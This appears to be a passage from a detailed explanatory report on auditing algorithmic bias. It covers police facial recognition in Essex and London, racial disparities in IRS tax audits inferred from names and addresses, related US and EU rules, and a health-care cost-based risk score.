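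However, passers-by aren't the same as residents. The year's deployments included two days at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture whose crowd differs from the neighborhood's residents. Still, the imbalance is probably more than chance on this simple test, and the police would need evidence about the crowds to show otherwise.

### Why the crowd isn't the only denominator

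A false alert happens when the software mistakes a passer-by for someone on the watchlist who looks like them. If the watchlist contains many young Black men, young Black men who walk past are more likely to be falsely matched, even if the software tells people apart equally well in every demographic group.

Suppose 36% of passers-by are Black, but 60% of the watchlist is. Suppose also that false matches happen only between two Black people or between two people who aren't Black, and are equally likely in either kind of pair. Black people's share of the false alerts is then:

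(0.36 × 0.60) / (0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.40) ≈ 46%

Using 46% instead of 36% raises the chance of eight or more in ten from 0.006 to about 0.03, and a more lopsided watchlist would raise it further. This would defend the algorithm but not the deployment, since a Black passer-by would still face 1.5 times the risk of anyone else. To judge the two separately, an auditor needs to know the watchlist's ethnic makeup. In *Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police say they don't routinely collect this information because they choose names based on crime data and intelligence.

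The three million figure is a count of scanned faces, so someone who walks past the same van repeatedly is counted each time. If Black residents pass the cameras more often than visitors do, their share of the scans is higher than their share of the people scanned. One person who resembles a suspect can also set off several alerts, which the binomial calculation would wrongly treat as independent. The police describe London's ten false alerts as ten people, so repeat alerts don't seem to affect that count.

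The count of false alerts also depends on police judgment. Officers can check a person's identity if they stop them, but otherwise the only evidence is an operator's opinion on whether two photographs show the same person. If an operator wrongly accepts a match and nobody stops the person, police record the false alert as correct.

The force could estimate the missing share with fairly little effort by having reviewers take a random sample of 1,000 faces from the year's footage, before the police delete it, and record each person's apparent ethnicity. That would give the Black share to within about 3 percentage points, plus any reviewer error. Looking closely at people whom the police have no reason to look at is a real drawback, but the cameras have already filmed them.

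Waiting for more false alerts would also help, but they accumulate slowly. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. If another year brought ten more false alerts with the same split, making 16 out of 20, the chance of getting at least 16 would be about 0.006 even if the crowd were half Black.

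### Counting the people the cameras miss

Police can't tell from live use how many people on the watchlist the system misses, because when it fails to flag a wanted person, they don't learn that the person was there. Kent Police define the true recognition rate as a share of the passes made by people "known to have passed through the zone of recognition", but in an ordinary crowd nobody knows who those people are.

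After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed the day's footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the technology's effects on different groups, reports that the software flagged nine people instead of five. The four extra people appeared to be on the watchlist, although the pictures weren't conclusive. Since one of the original five was the false alert, the live system may have found only four of the eight watchlist members flagged in the replay. The replay would still have missed anyone on the watchlist who scored below 40.

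An auditor can solve this problem by staging a test with volunteers. The auditor photographs them, adds the photographs to a watchlist and sends them past the camera a known number of times, then counts a miss each time the system fails to alert. To measure false alerts, the auditor runs the same footage against a watchlist that leaves the volunteers out, so any alert on them is an error. The volunteers also state their own ethnicity, so the auditor knows how many people in each group were tested.

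Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran such a test for Essex Police in February 2025, with 188 paid actors walking past police cameras during a live deployment in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that it also identified Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white people at about 10 in every 100.

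Four of the six misidentifications were of Black people. Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. With this denominator, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.03 that four or more of the six would be of Black people if misidentifications occurred at random. The Cambridge researchers similarly concluded that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive".

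Their caution is sensible, because a single misidentification determines whether the result looks significant. If three of the six had been Black, the chance would have been 0.15. But the police accounts omit the finding. Jennings summarizes the study as showing that "disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification", and Essex Police write that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

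### A second test of the same product

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Essex supplier's software on recorded video for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The footage came from an earlier test of the software that London uses, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022.

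| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Passes | 2,251 observations | 3,988 |
| Setting | Live police cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Replayed footage of five sunny days in 2022 |
| Software | Corsight, as Essex used it | Corsight Apollo 4 |
| Watchlist members identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Gap between Black and white people | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
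| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Both tests covered a range of thresholds, so the choice of 55 doesn't explain the difference in the table. The setting may explain some of it. The laboratory's volunteers had posed for a clear, front-facing photograph the same day, and the organizers had asked them not to look down at their phones near the camera. Even so, the identification rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day in Piccadilly Circus. The rate could well be lower on a winter day in Chelmsford with different cameras.

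The laboratory calculated an identification rate for each volunteer and then compared the averages across groups. This avoids treating ten walks by one person as ten independent pieces of evidence. A face that is hard for the software to identify will be hard every time. If the 3,988 passes had been independent, the standard error of the overall rate would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The laboratory reports 0.9, so the passes provided only as much information as about 1,200 independent ones. Cambridge's 2,251 observations came from only 188 people, so they call for the same caution.

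The laboratory tested for disparities between several groups using analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages differ by more than the variation within groups would explain. With three ethnic groups, the p-value was 0.23, meaning that differences at least this large would appear 23% of the time if the groups were alike. Splitting each ethnic group by sex gave a p-value of 0.15. The system identified Black men most often, at 94.3%, and white men least often, at 86.5%.

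A direct comparison of those two groups, however, gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the 7.8-point gap, based on the published standard errors. That overstates the evidence, because the pair is the most extreme of 15 possible pairs, but multiplying the p-value by 15 to correct for this still gives only about 0.04. The overall test missed the gap partly because it checks for any difference among six groups, and partly because standard analysis of variance assumes that results vary equally within each group, when Black men's results varied about half as much as white men's.

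The schedule may still explain part of the gap. More Black volunteers came on the Piccadilly Circus day, when the system did best, possibly for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups. Comparing volunteers within each day would show how much the schedule contributed.

### Making more errors in order to count them

False alerts were so rare at police settings that the laboratory had to create more. It used a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, roughly 90 times the size of the average Essex list, and tried thresholds well below 55. The watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, so its makeup couldn't cause a disparity, as a real watchlist's might.

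At a threshold of 40, the system raised a false alert on 10.2% of Black women's passes, 3.1% of Black men's and 0.2% of white women's. The differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant (p < 0.001). At 50 they were smaller but still significant. At 55 there were only seven false alerts, and the laboratory found no significant variation.

Those seven false alerts show why an auditor should count people as well as errors. Six were on Black volunteers, who made up 28% of all volunteers, but the published rates imply that five of the six came from one woman. Only three volunteers had any false alerts, and two of them were Black. If race made no difference, the chance of at least two of the three being Black would be about 0.19. An exact test that treated the seven alerts as independent would put the chance of six or more being on Black volunteers at about 0.002, which would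 make the evidence of bias look much stronger than it is.

The laboratory calls the software "equitable" at a setting of 55 because neither kind of disparity was statistically significant. For false alerts, this mistakes "no significant difference" for "no difference". The laboratory writes that there were too few alerts at that setting to reveal a disparity. The results at 40 and 50 make it reasonable to suspect that a disparity persists at 55 but is too small to detect with 401 volunteers.

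How much the disparity would matter depends on the size of the watchlist. The laboratory assumes that a list one-hundredth the size produces one-hundredth of the false alerts, and it compares the result with police guidance that suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, Black women's false alert rate would be about 1 in 375 with 18,000 faces on the list, which the laboratory judges not equitable. With 1,800 faces, it would be about 1 in 3,750, which passes. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how often false alerts happen and is weak evidence of whether the system treats people alike.

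### Do the two tests conflict?

Both tests found that the software identified Black people more often than white people, and men more often than women. The results differ mainly in statistical significance. The laboratory's standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +7 points for the gap between Black and white volunteers, which includes zero but also gaps large enough to matter.

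The interval doesn't quite reach Cambridge's 10-point gap. But percentage-point gaps tend to be smaller when the system finds nearly everyone. Comparing odds, the number of people identified for each one missed, allows for this. In the laboratory's test the odds were 9.9 for Black volunteers and 7.1 for white volunteers, a ratio of 1.4. A 10-point gap around Cambridge's overall rate, say 55% against 45%, gives a ratio of 1.5, so the two results are almost the same when measured by odds.

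Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises the county's public services, sensibly told the police not to ignore either study. It suggested they bring the two research teams together to work out why the results differed.

A higher correct-identification rate for Black people affects only people on a watchlist. If a Black man and a white man are both wanted for the same offense and walk past the same van, the Black man is more likely to be caught. He has no right to escape, but the police end up enforcing the law unevenly. When the police are looking for missing children, the disparity disadvantages white children, because the cameras are less likely to find them. A disparity in false alerts instead affects only people whom the police have no reason to stop.

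If the software tends to give Black faces higher scores, more of them will pass a threshold that is the same for everyone, which could produce both more correct matches and more false ones. That fits the laboratory's results for Black men at a threshold of 40, but not its results for Black women at 55. The system identified Black women slightly less often than average at that setting, even though it had wrongly flagged them most often at lower settings. The software seems to be worse at telling Black women apart, which no change of threshold would fix.

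### The pause and restart in Essex

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on August 26, 2025. The public learned of it in March 2026, when the data-protection regulator, the ICO, mentioned "potential accuracy and bias risks" in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force told Computer Weekly that it had paused because of potential bias in correct identifications (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*). Jennings also gives three false alerts in nine days as a more immediate reason.

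The force says on its website that poor-quality watchlist pictures caused all four false alerts it had recorded by then. According to Jennings, two of the pictures were tiny files, but a third was of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The fourth, a large file showing a missing child from the side, matched the wrong person with a score of 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but its watchlist consisted of police custody photographs, so the test couldn't show how the system performs on snapshots supplied by families.

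The supplier changed the system to reject small pictures and said it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. Both tests predate these changes, so neither measured exactly the software Essex uses now.

Cambridge researchers had suggested a lower threshold. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders. Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed using facial recognition in April 2026. The force has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

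That record is too short to show that the changes worked. Jennings reports that the force had four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces before the pause. At that rate, 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, with a 58% chance of none. Even the old rate is uncertain, because the force's website gives a total of "more than 108,000" faces for the same 76 deployments, which would make false alerts 24 times as common. The larger total is more plausible, since a single deployment in Southend scanned 39,401 faces.

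The website also lists one deployment with no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". Perhaps officers stopped the wrong person after a correct match. An audit that counted only the software's errors would miss that harm.

### A court ruling and retrospective searches

Thompson and Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, challenged London's use of the technology in court and lost in 2026. The court found that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A policy can meet that standard even if its false alerts fall unevenly, so the ruling doesn't settle what the eight-in-ten figure means. The force also cites a laboratory test that found its software balanced at the thresholds it uses (at least 0.6 and typically 0.64). That test covered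 a different product from the one used in Essex, and the two have different scoring scales.

Police forces also run retrospective searches, in which officers compare a picture from a security camera or a phone with stored photographs after an incident. After tests found bias in the algorithm used for these searches, the government asked the police inspectorate to examine the searches and bought a replacement algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of cognitec facevacs dbscan id v55* reports that the replacement has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". As in Essex, the strength of that evidence depends on how many people, and how many errors, the test included.

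## Tax audits in the United States: inferring race when nobody recorded it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so its records can't show directly whether it audits some racial groups more than others. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues inferred race from names and addresses on about 148 million tax returns. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Two of the eight authors worked at the IRS and the Treasury.

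In a tax audit, the IRS asks people, usually by mail, to prove what they claimed. If someone doesn't reply in time, the agency generally rejects the claim. Low-income taxpayers often don't get their refund until the audit ends, and a family that misses or misunderstands a letter can lose thousands of dollars it was entitled to.

### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of seeing some evidence about a Black person into the chance that a person with that evidence is Black:

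Pr(Black | surname, address) = Pr(surname, address | Black) × Pr(Black) / Pr(surname, address)

Nobody publishes how often each surname occurs at each address within each race. The US census does publish the racial makeup of people with common surnames and of small neighborhoods. To combine the two, the method assumes that surname and address are independent within each race:

Pr(surname, address | race) = Pr(surname | race) × Pr(address | race)

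In other words, among Black people, a surname gives no information about where someone lives, and the same holds for every other group. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(Black | surname, address) = Pr(Black | surname) × Pr(address | Black) / Σ [Pr(race | surname) × Pr(address | race)]

The sum in the denominator runs over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 of everyone else. The address is three times as likely for a Black person, so the probability that this person is Black is:

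(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56

Elzayn and colleagues also used first names, which add another factor of the same kind. If this person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the probability that the person is Black rises to 1.8 / 2.5, or 0.72.

The researchers call the independence assumption strong and probably false. For example, relatives often share a surname and live near each other. If the Black families with the most distinctive names also live in the most heavily Black neighborhoods, name and address partly repeat the same evidence. The method counts that overlap twice, so its probabilities come out too close to 0 or 1.

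### Three ways to use the probabilities

An analyst can turn these probabilities into audit rates in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. Imagine two areas with 10,000 taxpayers each, where the only clue to race is the area:

| | Black taxpayers | Audits of Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers | Audits of others | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 2,500 | 75 | 7,500 | 75 | 150 |
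| Area B | 7,500 | 300 | 2,500 | 50 | 350 |

In total, 3.75% of Black taxpayers and 1.25% of others face an audit, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. But the analyst sees only the last column and knows that a taxpayer in area A has a 25% chance of being Black, while one in area B has a 75% chance.

The simplest approach is a cut-off that counts anyone with a probability above 50% as Black, which means everyone in area B and nobody in area A. The gap is then 3.5% minus 1.5%, or 2 percentage points.

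Weighting instead splits each person between the groups. A taxpayer in area B counts as three-quarters of a person in the Black group and one-quarter of a person in the non-Black group. This gives audit rates of 3% for Black taxpayers and 2% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 1 percentage point.

Regression fits a straight line through the audit rates. The rate rises by 2 percentage points as the probability of being Black rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Extended from 0 to 1, the line rises by 4 points, which is the estimated gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers.

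The last column alone can't show which estimate is right. If race makes no difference within an area, the IRS audits 1.5% of each group in area A and 3.5% of each group in area B, and the true gap is 1 point. Weighting then estimates the gap exactly, while the cut-off gives twice the true figure. If only race matters, the IRS audits 4.5% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of others wherever they live, and the true gap is 4 points. Regression is then exact, and the cut-off gives half the true figure.

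A cut-off can therefore make the estimated disparity too large or too small. It puts some people in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike, but it also attributes other differences between the areas to race. An analyst who doesn't know the size of either bias can't tell which is larger.

### When two estimates bracket the true gap

The errors of the other two methods are easier to predict. Elzayn and colleagues proved the following for large samples, provided the probabilities are accurate:

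weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(audit, Black | probability)] / Var(Black)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(audit, probability | Black)] / Var(probability)

Weighting understates the gap if the covariance in its formula is positive, which happens when the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than other taxpayers with the same probability of being Black. Regression overstates the gap if the covariance in its formula is positive, which happens when, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher probability of being Black more. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, as in the table, where the true gap of 2.5 lies between 1 and 4. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but weighting gives the upper bound and regression the lower. If the signs differ, both estimates are too low or both are too high.

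Both were plausibly positive in tax data. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits over whether they can claim a child. Names and addresses only partly capture marital status. Black people with distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes than other Black people, and at some income levels lower earners face more audits.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues derived a related formula for the weighting error. Their formula compares people with identical names and addresses instead of people with the same probability, so it is hard to calculate when few people share both.

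Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021) more cautiously calculated bounds that allow every possibility consistent with two separate datasets, one linking the clues to race and the other linking them to the outcome. In the two-area example, Black taxpayers could have received all 500 audits or none, so the gap could be anywhere from −5 to +5 points. Elzayn and colleagues found the bounds just as unhelpful with the real tax data, because the bounds couldn't show which group the IRS audited more. These bounds are wide when the outcome is rare, because even a small group has enough members to account for every case.

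### What the tax records showed

The study's main results cover returns for 2014, when the IRS carried out 780,627 ordinary audits. The mean probability of being Black was 12.2%, in line with the census.

Weighting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. The sample was so large that the 95% confidence interval for the weighted gap ran only from 0.81 to 0.82. Almost all the uncertainty came from not knowing taxpayers' race, and adding another 148 million returns would not have reduced that uncertainty.

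A little algebra shows why. Both estimates divide the same quantity, the covariance between audits and the probability of being Black, by different numbers, so:

weighted gap / regression gap = Var(probability) / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the mean probability. The right-hand side measures how well names and addresses predict race, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. In the tax data it is about 0.6, so the lower estimate will be about 60% of the higher one for any outcome an analyst studies in the same population. Only better predictors of race can bring the two closer together. The estimates always have the same sign, so the second isn't independent evidence of which group fares worse.

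Between 70% and 73% of the overall gap came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Among claimants, Black taxpayers faced 2.9 to 4.4 times the audit rate of others. They made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers, but Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit explained only about a fifth of the gap in the study's main breakdown.

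### Checking the method against voters' own answers

The brackets are reliable only if the assumption about the two covariances holds, and testing it requires data on people whose race is known. North Carolina asks voters their race when they register. Treasury staff matched voters to taxpayers by name and address, which gave about 2.5 million records with self-reported race.

In this sample, Black taxpayers faced more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and within each race, people with a higher probability faced more audits. Both covariances were positive (p < 0.01) among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the sign of the second covariance was unclear and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so the upper bound for that group is unreliable.

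The researchers used the matched voters in North Carolina only to learn the direction of the errors. They could have reported the state's audit gap directly, but it might have differed from the national one. Their approach allows for such a difference, as long as both covariances are positive in the rest of the country too.

Even the check against voter records could fail, because the matching misses people who aren't registered or have moved, and both are probably more common among low earners. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the sample to resemble the country and when they used voter records from six other states. However, all seven states are in the South, and names and neighborhoods may relate to race and income differently in Chicago or Los Angeles. The study also cites separate work on residents of tax-subsidized apartments across the country, which confirmed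 that a gap exists.

A small sample of taxpayers whose race is known must still include enough audits to show the direction of each covariance. At the national audit rate, 2.5 million taxpayers would include about 13,000 audits, but a survey of 1,000 would include about five, which is too few. Researchers could still use that survey to check whether about 70% of people given a 0.7 probability of being Black describe themselves as Black.

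In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues extended the approach from selection rates to error rates, such as the false positive rate. They tested it on voter files and COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. Using known race for a small subset of the data, they obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

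### Where names and neighborhoods mislead

Many Black Americans have names and addresses that reveal little about their race. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of at least 90% of being Black, although about 12% are Black. A cut-off at 90% would therefore miss at least six in ten Black taxpayers. The Black taxpayers it found would mostly have distinctive names and live in heavily Black neighborhoods, so their audit rate might differ from that of the rest.

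Comparisons between subgroups can also mislead. Suppose the true racial gap is 2 points for both men and women, and only race affects who faces an audit. If names and addresses predict race with a strength of 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, on the scale above, weighting gives a gap of 1.2 points for men and 0.6 for women. An analyst could easily conclude that the system treats Black men worse than Black women, when the estimates differ only because the method is worse at identifying Black women.

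The probabilities can also be wrong for the people under study. The first-name data came from mortgage applications, and mortgage applicants tend to be better off than EITC claimants. In North Carolina, the method seemed to underestimate how many claimants were Black. The researchers corrected the probabilities using voters' answers, and separately repeated the analysis with addresses alone, which avoids the independence assumption. The results barely changed, so these errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. They could matter much more in a study looking for a difference of 10%.

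### The choice of what to look for

A gap in audit rates could arise because one group makes more errors on its tax returns. To test this, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns the IRS never chose. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS conducts to measure how common and how large errors are. Black claimants tended to underpay by more, but among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often.

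The IRS chose about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit with an automated program called the Dependent Database. The program scores returns using rules and predictions, and no person reviews the selection. Its stated purpose is to find people who claim credits they don't qualify for, which is only one way to underpay tax.

The researchers simulated other ways to choose the same number of returns to audit. Some used a model's predictions, and others used the actual errors that the random audits had found, as if the IRS could know them in advance.

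| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Looking for underpayment of any kind reverses the gap. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Some hide so much that they appear poor enough for the credit. Black claimants more often claim a child who doesn't meet the rules, which require the child to live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. The researchers think differences in family structure are one likely reason, since an unmarried partner may not be able to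 claim a child they help support.

The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. Even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be about 1.1 points, compared with almost 2 in reality. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The IRS checks family relationships against birth records, which more often lack the father's identity for children claimed by Black taxpayers, so their legitimate claims are harder to verify.

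These figures are weighted estimates. The North Carolina check covered only the IRS's actual audit choices, not the simulated ones, and the researchers had to approximate the agency's confidential model. Still, the pattern of errors on the returns makes the reversal credible.

Returns with the largest predicted underpayment averaged $10,164 in underpaid tax, compared with $5,952 for those with the largest predicted overclaims of credits. Credits are cheaper to audit, at about $23 per return, compared with $370 for a return with substantial business income. But the extra tax from auditing the first group would far exceed the extra cost, at least before appeals and unpaid bills. The IRS would need more trained examiners or would have to audit fewer claimants.

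How the IRS measures audit success can also reinforce the gap. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's watchdog, found that the IRS counts an audit as having found an error when the taxpayer doesn't respond. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because past results inform future audit plans, the agency could keep selecting people who don't answer letters, believing that they broke the rules.

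### The agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits, but he stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate. By September the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. Werfel (2023) promised Congress far fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said the IRS had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. He also promised to publish the results of two pilots of new selection methods.

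TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax, confirmed that the number of these audits had fallen significantly. The first of two IRS pilots began in August 2024 and looks for errors in business expenses. The second would use machine learning to find all kinds of credit errors, and the IRS expected to start it in fiscal 2025 and have results about a year later. For its own monitoring, the IRS estimates race with the same name-and-address method the researchers used.

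But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Whether a cut in audits counts as progress depends on the measure. If the IRS halved audits of all EITC claimants, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would fall from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited. The IRS agreed to define measures and monitor the demographics of audited taxpayers annually. It also accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which GAO lists as open, with progress notes from January 2025.

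The IRS has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News (*IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). The remaining audits still focus on the richest and the poorest taxpayers (Hood, 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*). With fewer specialists, the agency may find it harder to shift its audits toward business income.

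### Whether to infer or collect race at all

A file that gives every taxpayer a probability of being Black could do harm if it reached the people who choose audits. An official who treated everyone with a probability of 0.56 as Black would also mislabel 44% of them, and the people labeled would probably never know.

But the IRS already selected returns for audit without using race, and the gap arose anyway. Without inferring race, the agency could not have estimated the gap or known whether its changes helped. Refusing to infer race doesn't protect people from an algorithm that uses factors related to race, such as family structure.

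Keeping measurement separate from decisions eases much of the conflict. Misclassifying one person has little effect on a group average if analysts can bound its errors, but it can seriously harm that person if it informs a decision about them. Werfel told the Senate that the IRS uses the probabilities only to study past audits and won't use them to select taxpayers. In the North Carolina check, Treasury staff did the matching behind a firewall and gave the outside researchers anonymized results.

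Asking a sample of people their race is more accurate than inferring it, and it lets them choose whether to disclose it. To settle a federal housing lawsuit, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in 2022 to measure and reduce racial disparities in its advertising. Elzayn, Black and colleagues describe how Meta combined name-and-address inference with a voluntary survey run by the polling company YouGov, using cryptography to protect the answers. As in hiring audits, though, people who answer may differ from those who don't.

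### The US lending regulator drops the effects test

Lenders now have less legal reason to look for such gaps. In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a method for inferring race from public information. In April 2026, it issued a rule that removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

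According to *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, by the law firm WBK, the CFPB argues that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, doesn't provide for liability based on effects alone. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The previous test had been in the regulation since 1977. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

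Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also remains in force, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. A mortgage lender therefore still has a clear legal reason to measure racial gaps, while a company that offers only credit cards has less of one under federal law. States also have their own lending laws.

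### What EU law allows

European law, by contrast, generally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, so an organization needs a legal basis even to use such data to check for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) provides one by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as a company that develops hiring software. The new article also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use other AI systems and models. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

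This exceptional permission applies only when the data is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The organization must secure the data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For the newly covered organizations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The article explicitly states that these organizations have no duty to check for such bias.

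The EU justifies the extension by saying that the organization using a system can also cause bias. For example, a city that scores permit applications with a tool may need to check for bias in its own residents' results. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies had urged lawmakers to allow processing of sensitive data only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to National Law Review. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, says the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on this data.

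Two of the conditions could make bias checks harder. One bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data, so an independent auditor would probably have to rely on totals the company calculates. The other requires an organization to delete the data after correcting a bias, so it can't use the data later to test whether the correction lasted. The permission already applies, but the duties for high-risk systems, including bias checks, don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

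## A health-care risk score: measuring cost in place of illness

Unlike the IRS, which knew whom it had audited but not their race, many hospitals record patients' race but have no direct record of how much care each patient needs. Developers of health-care software have therefore often used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for that need.

The best-known example is a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the score at a large academic hospital.

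The software predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims. The data includes age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider other patients above the 55th percentile.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance and had reported their own race. They compared each patient's score with the patient's health and costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

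The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Medical tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The gap on HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

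The program could have distorted this comparison, because patients with high scores received help that might have improved their health. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

They then simulated a selection without the gap. They swapped the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

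A better score would probably change the selection by much less than the simulation did. The simulation used illnesses that a real score would have to predict. It also moved only Black patients in and white patients out, even if a sicker white patient was below the cut-off.

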